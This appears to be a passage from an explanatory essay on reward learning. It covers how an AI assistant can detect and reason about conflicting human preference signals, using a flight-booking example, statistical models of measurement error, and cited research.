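# When should an AI system ask humans to resolve conflicting preference signals?

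## Preference signals and what counts as a conflict

An AI system that acts for someone has to infer what that person wants from what they say, which options they pick, how they rate results, and where they correct the system. Each such observation is a *preference signal*. Researchers in reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from human behaviour, usually represent the goal as a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person is thought to want them.

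Signals about a user's preferences can point to different actions. For example, a user's instructions may suggest one purchase and their order history another. The system must then act on its best guess, wait, or ask the user. None of these is right in every case, because questions take up the user's time and wrong guesses can do more harm than wasting time. Choosing well starts with knowing what a signal can establish and when two signals really conflict.

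### The kinds of signal

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines six kinds of explicit feedback. A rating is a score for one attempt at a task, say from 1 to 10. A comparison is a choice of the better of two attempts. In a demonstration, the person does the task themselves, and in a correction, they improve a flawed attempt. A description assigns a value to a feature ("long layovers are bad") instead of a whole attempt, and a descriptive preference ranks two features.

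Economists make a coarser distinction, between *stated preference* (what a person says they want) and *revealed preference* (what their choices suggest they want). Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is closely related to the revealed-preference approach, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

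People also give evidence without meaning to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, mention a person who pushes a robot away or switches it off in a panic, and shoes lined up neatly by a door, which suggest that somebody wanted them that way. They propose to treat all of these as choices. For each signal, the system's designer specifies the options that the person had (the *choice set*) and what each option stands for in terms of the system's own behaviour (the *grounding*). For an assistant that books flights for a user named Alice, the scheme comes out roughly like this:

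| Signal | Options Alice had | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two flights on the screen | The flight she picked |
| Past booking | Every flight on sale that day | The flight she booked |
| Correction | Every change she could have made to a draft itinerary | The itinerary after her change |
| Statement | Everything she might have said instead | Any flight that fits her words |
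| Switching the assistant off | Off, or letting it carry on | What the assistant had done so far, and nothing more |
| Praise or blame | One or the other | Praise: the assistant's own booking. Blame: the booking she had expected |

Mistakes arise in the middle column because, for most signals, nobody sees the full list of options. If Alice's employer runs a travel site that lists only budget fares, her cheap bookings are weak evidence of thrift. The meaning of a statement also depends on what else the person could have said. A robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

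### Alice's flights

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a toy example in which an assistant finds four flights for Alice: ($1, 9 h), ($2, 5 h), ($6, 2 h) and ($9, 1 h). Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest she prefers the cheapest.

Let *w* be the weight that Alice puts on time, between 0 and 1, and define the loss from a flight as

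(1 − *w*) × dollars + *w* × hours.

The reward is the loss with a minus sign in front, so a lower loss is better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues read her statement as a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her bookings as −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Dividing by ten gives *w* = 0.9 for the statement and *w* = 0.1 for the bookings.

| Flight | Loss if *w* = 0.9 (statement) | Loss if *w* = 0.1 (bookings) |
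|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 h | 8.2 | **1.8** |
| $2, 5 h | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| $6, 2 h | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| $9, 1 h | **1.8** | 8.2 |

Her statement leads to the last flight and her bookings to the first. Each of the four flights is best for some range of *w*: the $1 flight below 0.2, the $2 flight from 0.2 to about 0.57, the $6 flight from there to 0.75, and the $9 flight above 0.75. So wanting the shortest of these flights shows only that *w* exceeds 0.75, and habitually taking the cheapest shows only that it is below 0.2. The values 0.9 and 0.1 are convenient points inside those ranges.

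### Why every signal needs a human model

Both inferences assume that Alice says what she means and books what she likes. An assumption like this, about how a person's preferences produce the signals the system observes, is called a *human model*. Without a human model, a signal is not evidence about preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Alice's cheap bookings therefore fit equally well with a sensible traveller who likes to save money, one who loves expensive flights but gets every decision backwards, or one who would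 have clicked the top result whatever she wanted.

That much is nearly trivial to prove. It is more troubling that the usual remedies fail. More data cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already knows the behaviour perfectly. Preferring simple explanations does not help, since the backwards traveller takes hardly more code to describe than the sensible one. To rule her out, the designers have to supply a judgement about what people are like. *What does an imperfect agent want?*, an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong (2016), sorts the available judgements into four rough groups: assuming people know and pursue their true reward function, fitting whichever function matches them best, using a proxy such as their answers to questions to define what they want, or modelling their biases explicitly and correcting for them. He favours some automated version of the last.

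Most reward learning settles for something simpler. Jeon and colleagues suppose that people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here *C* is the choice set, *c*\* is the option the person chose, ψ is the grounding and *r* is the reward function. Where an option could stand for several outcomes, the formula uses their average reward. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. After seeing the choice, the system uses the formula to shift its belief towards the reward functions that made that choice likely.

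The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0, they choose at random. As β grows without limit, their chance of making a mistake approaches zero. In between, they make small mistakes more often than large ones.

The value of β determines how strongly a signal counts as evidence. Suppose Alice once faced the same four flights and took the $1 one. With β = 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 61% if *w* = 0.1 and 0.1% if *w* = 0.9, so a single booking favours the thrifty reading by nearly 600 to 1. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 32% and 16%, so the same booking favours that reading by only about 2 to 1. Ten independent bookings like it would be needed to reach roughly 700 to 1.

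Designers often leave β at 1 for every kind of signal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue against this because people err more at harder tasks, and demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. They also show that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, and so advise erring low. An overestimate makes the system overconfident, so that a single mistake by the person can nearly rule out the true reward function, while an underestimate mostly makes the system cautious.

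Even with a well-chosen β, the formula is an approximation. Skalse and Abate (2022) observe in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the real relation between human preferences and human behaviour is far more complex than any of the standard models. This problem is called *misspecification*, and we should not expect to eliminate it. It occurs when the human model doesn't capture how people actually behave, or when the candidate reward functions don't include the true one.

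### Conflict and material conflict

Two signals *conflict* when, each interpreted through its human model, they support incompatible conclusions about what the person wants. Alice's signals conflict because no *w* is both above 0.75 and below 0.2. The definition includes the human model because a change in the model can remove a conflict. If the assistant learns that those earlier bookings all came from the budget-only travel site, they become compatible with almost any *w*, and the conflict disappears even though Alice has said and done nothing new. Incompatibility is also a matter of degree, because with a finite β no choice completely rules out any weight.

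A *material conflict* is one that changes which available action is best. Suppose a fifth flight becomes available at $1.50 and 1.5 hours. Its loss is 1.5 whatever *w* is, while the best of the original four flights has a loss of 1.8 under either reading. The fifth flight is the best choice for every weight between about 0.06 and 0.94. The assistant still doesn't know whether Alice cares more about time or money, but the conflict is not material for this booking, so the assistant doesn't need to resolve it.

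Materiality therefore depends on the available options as well as on Alice. If the fifth flight sells out, the assistant faces the original four-flight choice again. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make the same point with a robot in a kitchen. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, nobody needs to choose between them, but they may lead to different behaviour in another kitchen. The definition also ignores how much is at stake. Taking the wrong extreme among the original four flights means a loss of 8.2 instead of 1.8, but a conflict that changes the best choice over a few cents is just as material, though hardly worth anyone's attention.

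Conflicts of this kind are common in at least one setting where researchers have counted them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people choose between lotteries in pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. They analysed 267 of these participants. One agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a participant's earlier choices, and another was given only the instructions. The two agents predicted different choices in 25% of cases (28% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude). Because each pair offered only two options, every disagreement was material and exactly one agent was right. The agent given the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of participants' later choices and the agent given the instructions 71%, so the first was right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements and the second in about 11. A system that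 always relied on the same signal would have been wrong in a large share of the conflicts, whichever signal it used.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can be unaware that their stated preferences differ from their choices. In the study, 50 people compared pairs of emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft. When asked afterwards what had driven their choices, they ranked urgency first on average. But their choices followed the effort of writing the email, and urgency had no detectable effect. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion. That seems too strong, because effort came close behind urgency in the stated ranking (an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06), and because the headline result pools everyone's choices, which makes it better evidence about the group than about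 any individual.

### Problems that resemble a conflict

Alice may want the shortest flight while her employer, who pays, wants the cheapest. The numbers would be the same as those above, but here two people disagree. The assistant has no single *w* to discover, and asking Alice what she wants will not settle what she and her employer should do. Jeon and colleagues describe how to combine several people's preferences ethically as an open problem.

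Vague requests are a separate case. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates requests with several valid interpretations from requests that lack something essential. "Book the earliest flight" is a single signal with two readings, since it could mean the first flight to leave or the first to land. "Book a reasonable flight", an example from the paper, leaves the assistant without a budget. Alice's two signals are both clear, but they give the assistant different answers.

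Conflicting preferences are easier to confuse with conflicting facts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight situations in which an AI agent should hold back, with separate entries for missing parameters, ambiguous actions, conflicting constraints and conflicting evidence. Its example of conflicting evidence is a document whose metadata gives its version as 2024 while a registry lists 2025, a conflict that doesn't involve anyone's preferences. A person's wishes can also be clear when their constraints conflict. If Alice asks for a flight that costs under $5 and takes no more than two hours, none of the original four flights meets both conditions, but she may still want both.

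*PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests assistants on requests that look fine on their own but clash with a stored fact. For example, a user asks for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend, and the assistant's records show that the friend has a shellfish allergy. The user has forgotten about the allergy or never knew of it, so their preferences don't conflict. But some of the stored facts in *PACE* are the user's own values. A recorded value is evidence of what the user wants, so a request that clashes with one is a preference conflict.

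### Acting, waiting and asking

When the assistant faces a material conflict, it can act, wait or ask. Acting means booking one of the flights now and accepting the loss if the guess is wrong. Waiting means avoiding any step that closes off an option, in the hope that better evidence arrives. Asking means sending Alice a *query*, a question meant to settle what she wants.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method for merging two conflicting reward functions into a range of candidates, but they still think the assistant should check with Alice before it books. They do not recommend asking about everything. They note that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how its owners want the walls painted before it would bake a cake. Pu and colleagues say more generally that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the disruption of asking.

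Liu and colleagues group refusing, asking and withholding an action together as "abstention". For Alice's assistant, the difference between waiting and asking matters, because asking takes a minute of Alice's attention, while waiting takes none but the $1 fare may be gone by the evening.

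## When disagreement reveals measurement error, and how it is detected

Whether Alice's assistant should act, wait or ask depends partly on why her signals conflict. One explanation is *measurement error*, the gap between what a signal indicates and the preference the system is trying to measure. The error may be random, as when Alice clicks the wrong fare, or systematic, as when she always exaggerates how rushed she is.

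The argument from a conflict to an error needs two premises:

1. The two signals measure the same preference.
2. The gap between them is larger than the noise that the human models allow for.

If both are true, at least one of the human models is very likely wrong. It may leave out a bias, or it may only underestimate the noise in its signal. If the expected noise can explain the gap, the signals still contain error, but the models already account for that error, so the conflict gives the assistant no reason to revise them.

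Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. They conclude that if one system learns from her words and another from her choices, at least one of them is confidently wrong, but they leave open which. Alice may have mentioned the toast only to impress her friends, in which case the system that took her at her word has misread her. Or she may really want to eat healthily but give in to cake in moments of weakness, in which case the system that learned from her choices has mistaken weakness for preference.

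Both signals may also be wrong. If each signal could be wrong about any weight in the reward function, the true reward function in the flight example could combine the −1 per dollar from Alice's statement with the −1 per hour from her bookings. *w* would then be 0.5, and the best choice would be the $2 flight, which neither signal favoured. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the system to keep such mixtures among its candidates, along with every trade-off in between.

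### Do the signals measure the same preference?

A system can work out what a person values in roughly four ways. It can infer their values from their choices, assuming they are more or less rational. It can rely on what they say. It can use emotions such as regret, surprise and joy. Or it can define their values as the result of an ideal procedure, such as what they would conclude after long reflection in good conditions. These methods mostly agree in everyday life. For example, someone who regrets a decision tends to complain about it and avoid making it again.

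This agreement can mislead, as an analogy from the AI alignment literature illustrates. Suppose a town has only two kinds of weather, sunshine and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together there, so residents can use any one of them in place of the others. On the first rainy day the measurements diverge, even though every instrument still works, because each measures something different. It makes no sense to ask which one gives the true reading of "the weather". Similarly, a person's choices, statements and regrets may diverge in an unfamiliar situation even if every human model is right about the thing it describes.

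Each method also fails in ordinary situations. Some of the Chicago White Sox players were trying to lose in 1919, so anyone who assumed they wanted to win would have misread their goals. We don't expect candid statements in a courtroom or a political debate, and people pay to be frightened by films. We usually know when to discount a signal, much as the townspeople could learn to ignore their instruments at weekends if the readings diverged then. But nobody has a formal rule for recognising these exceptions, and people disagree about some of them.

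Ideal reflection, in which people work out what human values are under the best conditions anyone can arrange, could still go wrong, though it's hard to see what could track those values better. Social pressure might distort the group's conclusions, or the strange environment might change the people in it for the worse. If we can recognise such an outcome as a mistake, the procedure can't be what defines the right answer. Defenders answer that the participants can prevent any failure we can anticipate, because they could foresee the same dangers, isolate part of the process and inspect it from outside. Critics doubt that the participants would notice in time, since they might already have altered themselves.

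The critics are right about the definition. If the procedure could give a wrong answer, something other than the procedure makes that answer wrong. But this doesn't show that ideal reflection would diverge from what people value, and ideal reflection might still be the best measurement available. Alice's assistant can't run such a procedure, so it has to work with signals that it has seen agree only in familiar situations.

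The assistant can test whether conflicting signals measure the same preference by comparing signals from similar situations. Suppose most of Alice's cheap bookings were for holidays, and she asked for the shortest flight before a job interview. The assistant should compare her request with her earlier work trips. If she took fast flights on those, the conflict disappears, because the holiday bookings measured what she wants on holiday. If she took cheap flights on those too, it becomes more likely that both signals measure the same preference and that one of them is inaccurate.

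This test leaves less data because it discards every booking of the wrong kind. It also can't help with a trip unlike any Alice has taken before, where the signals are most likely to conflict. And it assumes that Alice had a settled preference before anyone tried to measure it.

### How large a gap noise can explain

Suppose that both signals do measure Alice's true weight on time, *w*, and that each adds some error:

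$$x_1 = w + e_1, \qquad x_2 = w + e_2$$

Let the errors average zero, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *r*. Subtracting one signal from the other removes *w* and leaves *e*₁ − *e*₂. The variance of the gap is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r\,s_1 s_2$$

The square root of this is the standard deviation of the gap, which is the typical size of a gap that comes from noise alone. Alice's statement gave 0.9 and her bookings gave 0.1, a gap of 0.8, but the smallest gap that fits her behaviour is 0.55 (from 0.2 to 0.75). The table shows both gaps in standard deviations.

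| Error in each signal (*s*) | Correlation (*r*) | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap of 0.8 | Gap of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If the signals are precise, noise can't plausibly explain the conflict, and at least one of the human models must be wrong. If each signal has an error of 0.4, the same conflict is unremarkable, because normally distributed errors produce a gap of at least 1.4 standard deviations about 16% of the time. That figure is approximate, since *w* has to lie between 0 and 1 and errors as large as 0.4 can't be exactly normal. A positive correlation between the errors makes the gap more surprising, because errors that move together should keep the signals close.

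The answer therefore depends heavily on *s*, and one way to estimate it is to ask people the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues did this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026). In conjoint surveys, people choose between two options that differ in several respects, such as political candidates or housing developments, much as they might choose between flights that differ in price and length. The team re-ran eight published studies. Each respondent made five choices and then faced the first one again, with the left and right options swapped. On average, 77% picked the same option, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across studies. None of the 9,472 respondents in the team's 13 surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

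To turn such figures into an error rate, let τ be the probability that an answer doesn't match the person's preference. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$A = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$$

and solving for τ gives

$$\tau = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If 25% of people change their answer, *A* is 0.75 and τ is about 0.15, so around 15% of the answers are wrong. The error rate is lower than the rate of change because either of the two answers could be wrong. In about 2% of cases both are wrong, and the person looks consistent.

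The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent once we know the person's preference. If people misread the same detail both times, their two answers match too often and the formula underestimates τ. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail, for example if some people hide their support for an unpopular candidate.

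They also found that reliability hardly varied with how complicated the options were or how much they differed. This fits poorly with the formula that Jeon and colleagues use, in which mistakes become more common as the options get closer in reward. It doesn't directly contradict the formula, since options can look very different and still be equally attractive, but a designer who relies on the formula should check whether it describes the errors people make.

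Ordinary survey questions are less noisy than conjoint questions. In a separate survey that Clayton and colleagues repeated after about a week, people gave the same answer to conjoint questions 79.5% of the time and to simple questions about party and policy between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time. By the formula above, the error rate is about 12% for the conjoint questions and between 1% and 7% for the simple ones. However, Clayton and colleagues expect simple questions to be less valid, because they leave out the trade-offs that real choices involve. The lower error rate may therefore not be enough reason for an assistant to trust Alice's plain statement over her bookings. Alice may say every time that she prefers short flights, but the assistant would still know little about how much she would pay for one.

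Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that better questions won't remove most of this noise. In 53 surveys of their own, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. In an American election study from 1948 the figure was somewhere between 11% and 33%, so decades of progress in questionnaire design seem to have made little difference. Jenke and King blame randomness in people themselves. (They reserve the term "measurement error" for flaws in the questions, whereas the definition used here covers both.)

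Jenke and King support this with experiments. In four of them, they rewrote questions from a major American election survey to follow best practice, and none of the changes had a significant effect on how often people changed their answers. In another, they told respondents that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better and asked them to vote for four offices. The best strategy is to pick Candidate A every time, but across eight versions, between 45% and 66% of respondents split their votes. These elections were imaginary, though, and Jenke and King say that people depart from the best strategy especially often when little is at stake, so Alice may be more consistent when she is spending her own money.

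The survey results still give a useful baseline. Two yes-or-no signals that are each wrong 15% of the time will disagree in about 25% of cases, even if neither is biased and both human models are correct. The two AI agents in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment also disagreed in 25% of cases. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but disagreement at that rate alone is not a sign of bias.

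For the same reason, one cheap booking is weak evidence against Alice's statement, but several in a row are stronger evidence. If she really wants the faster of two flights and picks the cheaper one by mistake 15% of the time, she will do so three times in a row only about 0.3% of the time, again assuming the errors are independent. If all three bookings came from her employer's budget-only site, they share a cause and are little more evidence than one booking.

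### Errors that both signals share

The gap between two signals shows only the errors that differ between them. Suppose a bias *b* affects both signals equally:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (w + b + e_1) - (w + b + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

Comparing two signals cancels any bias they share, however large it is. Suppose Alice's true weight on time is 0.8, but years of advertisements for low fares have led her to both talk and book as if it were 0.3. Her signals agree, so the assistant books the $2 flight without asking her. By her true weight, that flight has a loss of 4.4, compared with 2.6 for the $9 flight.

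In Jenke and King's example, adding the word "baby" to a survey question about abortion may make many more people give a pro-life answer. If researchers ask the question twice with that wording, both sets of answers should shift by about the same amount, and people will seem no less consistent than before. For the same reason, better wording can reduce bias without making answers more stable.

Agreement between preference signals is therefore weaker evidence that they are accurate than disagreement is that at least one is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a method for combining two reward functions to preserve whatever both agree on, so that the system can do useful work. If both lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap. But they acknowledge that this backfires if both reward functions favour the same undesirable behaviour. A system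 that relies more on agreement is less protected against mistakes that both reward functions share.

If the biases differ, the average gap is *b*₁ − *b*₂. A persistent gap therefore measures the difference between the biases, but not the size of either one. A gap of 0.8 could mean that Alice's statements are 0.8 too high, that her bookings are 0.8 too low, or that her statements are 0.4 too high and her bookings 0.4 too low.

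### What a third signal adds

With two signals, the assistant can't tell how much each of them contributes to the noise. A third can help. Suppose that Alice also rates her trips afterwards, and that the assistant has her statements (signal 1), bookings (signal 2) and ratings (signal 3) for many trips. Let *V*₁₂ be the variance of the difference between her statements and her bookings, and define *V*₁₃ and *V*₂₃ in the same way. If the errors are independent, then

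$$V_{12} = s_1^2 + s_2^2, \qquad V_{13} = s_1^2 + s_3^2, \qquad V_{23} = s_2^2 + s_3^2$$

Adding *V*₁₂ to *V*₁₃ and subtracting *V*₂₃ leaves twice the variance of her statements, so

$$s_1^2 = \frac{V_{12} + V_{13} - V_{23}}{2}$$

The other two follow in the same way. For example, if *V*₁₂ = 0.17, *V*₁₃ = 0.05 and *V*₂₃ = 0.20, the standard deviations are 0.1 for the statements, 0.4 for the bookings and 0.2 for the ratings. The assistant then knows that the bookings are the noisiest signal without observing Alice's true preference.

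This only works if the errors are independent. Alice's statements and ratings are both self-reports, so both may reflect how she likes to see herself. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, *V*₁₃ falls from 0.05 to 0.03, and the formula gives the statements a variance of zero. The statements then look perfectly accurate, and the bookings look slightly noisier than they are. A stronger correlation would produce a negative variance, which is impossible, so the assistant could tell that the assumption had failed. A weaker correlation would still distort the results, but without an impossible value to reveal the problem.

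The formula also can't detect a constant bias, because adding the same amount to every statement leaves all three variances unchanged. The average gaps can show that Alice's statements are, for example, 0.3 higher than both her bookings and her ratings. These gaps would be the same whether the statements were 0.3 too high or the bookings and ratings were both 0.3 too low, so the assistant can't assume that the two signals that agree are correct. It needs some evidence about Alice that doesn't come from comparing the signals with each other.

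### Detecting conflict in reward learning

Reward functions usually have more than one parameter, so a system can't always subtract one signal from another. If it has learned a separate reward function from each signal, comparing their parameters can overstate or understate the disagreement. A reward of −2 per dollar and −18 per hour leads to exactly the same choices as −1 and −9. Weights of 0.8 and 0.95 also lead to the same flight, while weights of 0.19 and 0.21 lead to different flights despite being almost identical.

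It's usually better to compare the behaviour that each reward function leads to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe behaviour by its *feature expectations*, the average amount of each relevant feature that results from following a reward function. For Alice, the features are dollars and hours. The reward function based on her statement leads to 9 dollars and 1 hour, and the one based on her bookings leads to 1 dollar and 9 hours. The assistant can also compare one feature at a time. If both reward functions lead to an aisle seat but to different fares, the conflict is about the fare, and the assistant has nothing to resolve about the seat.

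A material conflict can still be trivial, so the assistant should also check how badly the best option under each reward function scores under the other. At *w* = 0.21, taking the $1 flight instead of the $2 flight raises the loss by only 0.05.

These checks cover only the current options, so the assistant has to repeat them when the fares change. For a system that will work in a new environment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the candidates to include the true reward function.

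Many systems never learn separate reward functions. They pool all the signals from the start, which makes conflicts harder to see. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the usual calculation for a robot that learns from demonstrations (*D*), corrections (*C*) and rankings of its attempts (*Q*):

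$$P(\theta \mid D, C, Q) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\, P(C \mid \theta)\, P(Q \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights in the reward function. For each candidate θ, the robot multiplies its prior belief in θ by the likelihood of each kind of signal given θ, then rescales the results to add up to one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that rescaling can produce garbage when the signals conflict because of misspecification. Every candidate then makes at least one signal very unlikely, so all the products are tiny, but rescaling turns them into what looks like an ordinary belief.

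The flight example shows how this happens. Suppose the assistant considers only three values of *w*, all equally likely at first. It treats Alice's statement as a choice of the $9 flight, and it has also seen her book the $1 flight once. With β = 1, the formula from Jeon and colleagues gives:

| *w* | Probability of the statement | Probability of the booking | Product | Belief after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
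| 0.1 | 0.1% | 61% | 0.06% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 11% | 1.2% | **90%** |
| 0.9 | 62% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 5% |

The assistant is now 90% sure that Alice cares equally about dollars and hours (*w* = 0.5), and it books the $2 flight. Nothing she has said or done suggests that she wants that flight. If she repeats both the statement and the booking, the assistant's confidence that *w* = 0.5 rises to 99%.

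The assistant could catch this by checking absolute fit before rescaling, which means checking whether even its best candidate makes the data reasonably likely. Someone with *w* = 0.5 would pick one of the two middle flights about 78% of the time, so the chance that two statements and two bookings would all land on the extremes is about 0.2%. Given the human model the assistant is using, the same data that made it 99% confident are therefore strong evidence that none of its candidates is right.

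The assistant can use the check to detect that something is wrong with the combination of human model and candidates, but not to identify what. The check also misses any error that a wrong candidate can explain. For example, if the assistant had seen only Alice's bookings from the budget site, *w* = 0.1 would fit them very well.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, build a similar check into the learning itself. Their robot estimates the rationality parameter β together with the reward function, instead of fixing β in advance. If a candidate reward function explains the person's behaviour well, the estimate of β for that candidate is high. If none does, the behaviour seems random under every candidate, and all the estimates are low.

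Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three things a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. They first gave the robot a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table. It identified the right goal and settled on the highest available β. A real person's demonstration of the same goal was less precise, and the robot still identified the goal but with a lower β. The last demonstration was again simulated and perfect, but its goal was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot could not represent. Its belief spread almost evenly over all the possible goals, at the lowest values of β.

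Values of β can be compared across candidate reward functions only if the functions share a common scale, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Bobu and colleagues set the scale by fixing the length of the weight vector at one. In the flight example, the weights on dollars and hours already add up to one, which serves the same purpose.

The method gives a very different result from the table above when it is applied to one statement in favour of the $9 flight and one $1 booking. For every possible *w*, the value of β that best explains the pair is zero, which means that Alice picks flights at random. A higher β, meaning a more rational Alice, would make at least one of the two choices so unlikely that random choice explains the pair better. The assistant was 90% sure of *w* = 0.5 when β was fixed, but now it has no reason to prefer any weight.

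In this case, giving each signal its own β doesn't reveal which one is unreliable. Alice could be saying exactly what she wants and booking at random, or the other way round. Both explanations give the data a probability of up to 25%, so the data provide no reason to prefer either.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person should stop and ask for clarification when the most likely β falls below some threshold for every candidate. For robots that receive occasional physical corrections, they suggest it may be appropriate to ignore a correction that no candidate explains. The second rule is riskier. The person may be correcting the robot because its designers forgot something, and the robot would then ignore the corrections it most needs.

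Choosing a suitable threshold is also hard. A clumsy demonstration lowers β even if the robot's candidates include the right goal, so a threshold that suits simple comparisons could cause false alarms with demonstrations.

The opposite failure is more serious. Someone who makes the same mistake every time appears highly rational but with the wrong reward function. Alice's bookings on the budget site would produce a high β and a low *w*. Bobu and colleagues describe a related limitation. If a person wants something outside the robot's set of candidates, but the robot can still explain their behaviour fairly well, it treats the mismatch as slight noise.

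A richer set of candidates doesn't fully solve this problem. Mehta and Losey replace the fixed list of features with neural networks trained to score a person's demonstrations and corrections above similar alternatives, so their robot can learn about things its designers never thought to include. But Bobu and colleagues point out that more expressive candidates make misspecification easier to mistake for noise, because one of them will probably fit whatever the person has done so far. Training several networks and checking whether they disagree doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they can all learn the same mistake from the same data.

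Bobu and colleagues think that only much more human input can expose such errors, because any one action may fit some candidate, and it takes many actions to show that no candidate fits them all. They add that researchers still need to work out how to ask for diverse enough input. Another hundred bookings from the budget site would only make Alice's assistant more confident that she is thrifty, but a few from a site that also sells fast flights could show that she isn't.

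## Disagreement that is not measurement error

Alice's signals may conflict even when the assistant reads each one correctly, because she may not have one settled preference. Her preferences may compete, may have changed since her last booking, or may have formed only when the assistant asked. On some matters she may have no preference at all. A question that resolves one kind of conflict can be useless for another.

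### Different contexts and changed preferences

Two signals can measure different things even when they seem to be about the same thing. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how much it matters in general that a language model is factual, creative, safe and so on. Most of these people then talked to several models, scored the replies, and said how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite. Their general answers correlated only weakly with their answers about actual conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. The mismatch need not be an error, since a person can value creativity in general but not want it when asking for the population of China.

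The assistant can check Alice's request against her earlier work trips only if it knows which trips were for work. If it stores only dates and fares, it can't tell a flight to a funeral from a flight to a holiday. In that case, the most useful question to ask Alice is what this trip is for, because she can answer it without weighing money against time.

Preferences also change. Suppose Alice's last twelve bookings were six cheap flights followed by six fast ones. Only two of the 924 possible orders separate the two kinds perfectly, so a random order would do so about 0.2% of the time. A system that pools her bookings by multiplying their likelihoods will miss the split, because a product is the same in any order. It will estimate that Alice cares moderately about both time and money, when she used to care about money and now cares about time.

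A clean split between Alice's earlier and later signals shows that something changed, but not necessarily her preference. Her employer may have started paying for her flights, for example. If the only new evidence is one remark that she wants the shortest flight, there is no such split. The remark could be the first sign of a lasting change or apply only to this trip.

### Competing preferences

Suppose Alice is saving for a flat and has told the assistant to keep her travel cheap. Late at night, an airline offers her a $300 upgrade with a ten-minute countdown, and she takes it. She has done this on four of her last five trips. Alice holds both the considered preference behind her instruction and the impulsive one behind her upgrades, so the conflict between them is not measurement error.

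One way to model this is to give Alice two reward functions, one impulsive and one considered, and let *q* be the probability that she acts on the impulsive one when offered an upgrade. If she always accepts when acting on the impulsive function and always declines when acting on the considered one, four upgrades in five trips suggest that *q* is about 0.8. More trips would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show how much weight the impulsive function should get, because *q* measures only how often she acts on it.

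The considered aim shouldn't always win, because some people are too strict with themselves, and Alice might be better off for an occasional comfortable flight. Asking her what she prefers doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer depends on when the assistant asks. By choosing the time, the assistant also chooses which preference she will express. During the countdown she will say that she wants the upgrade, but on Sunday, with her bank statement open, she will say that she doesn't.

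The assistant could instead ask her to decide whether it should block upgrade offers until she has saved her deposit. She would then be setting a rule for both preferences, and the assistant wouldn't have to treat either one as the real one.

### Preferences that depend on the question

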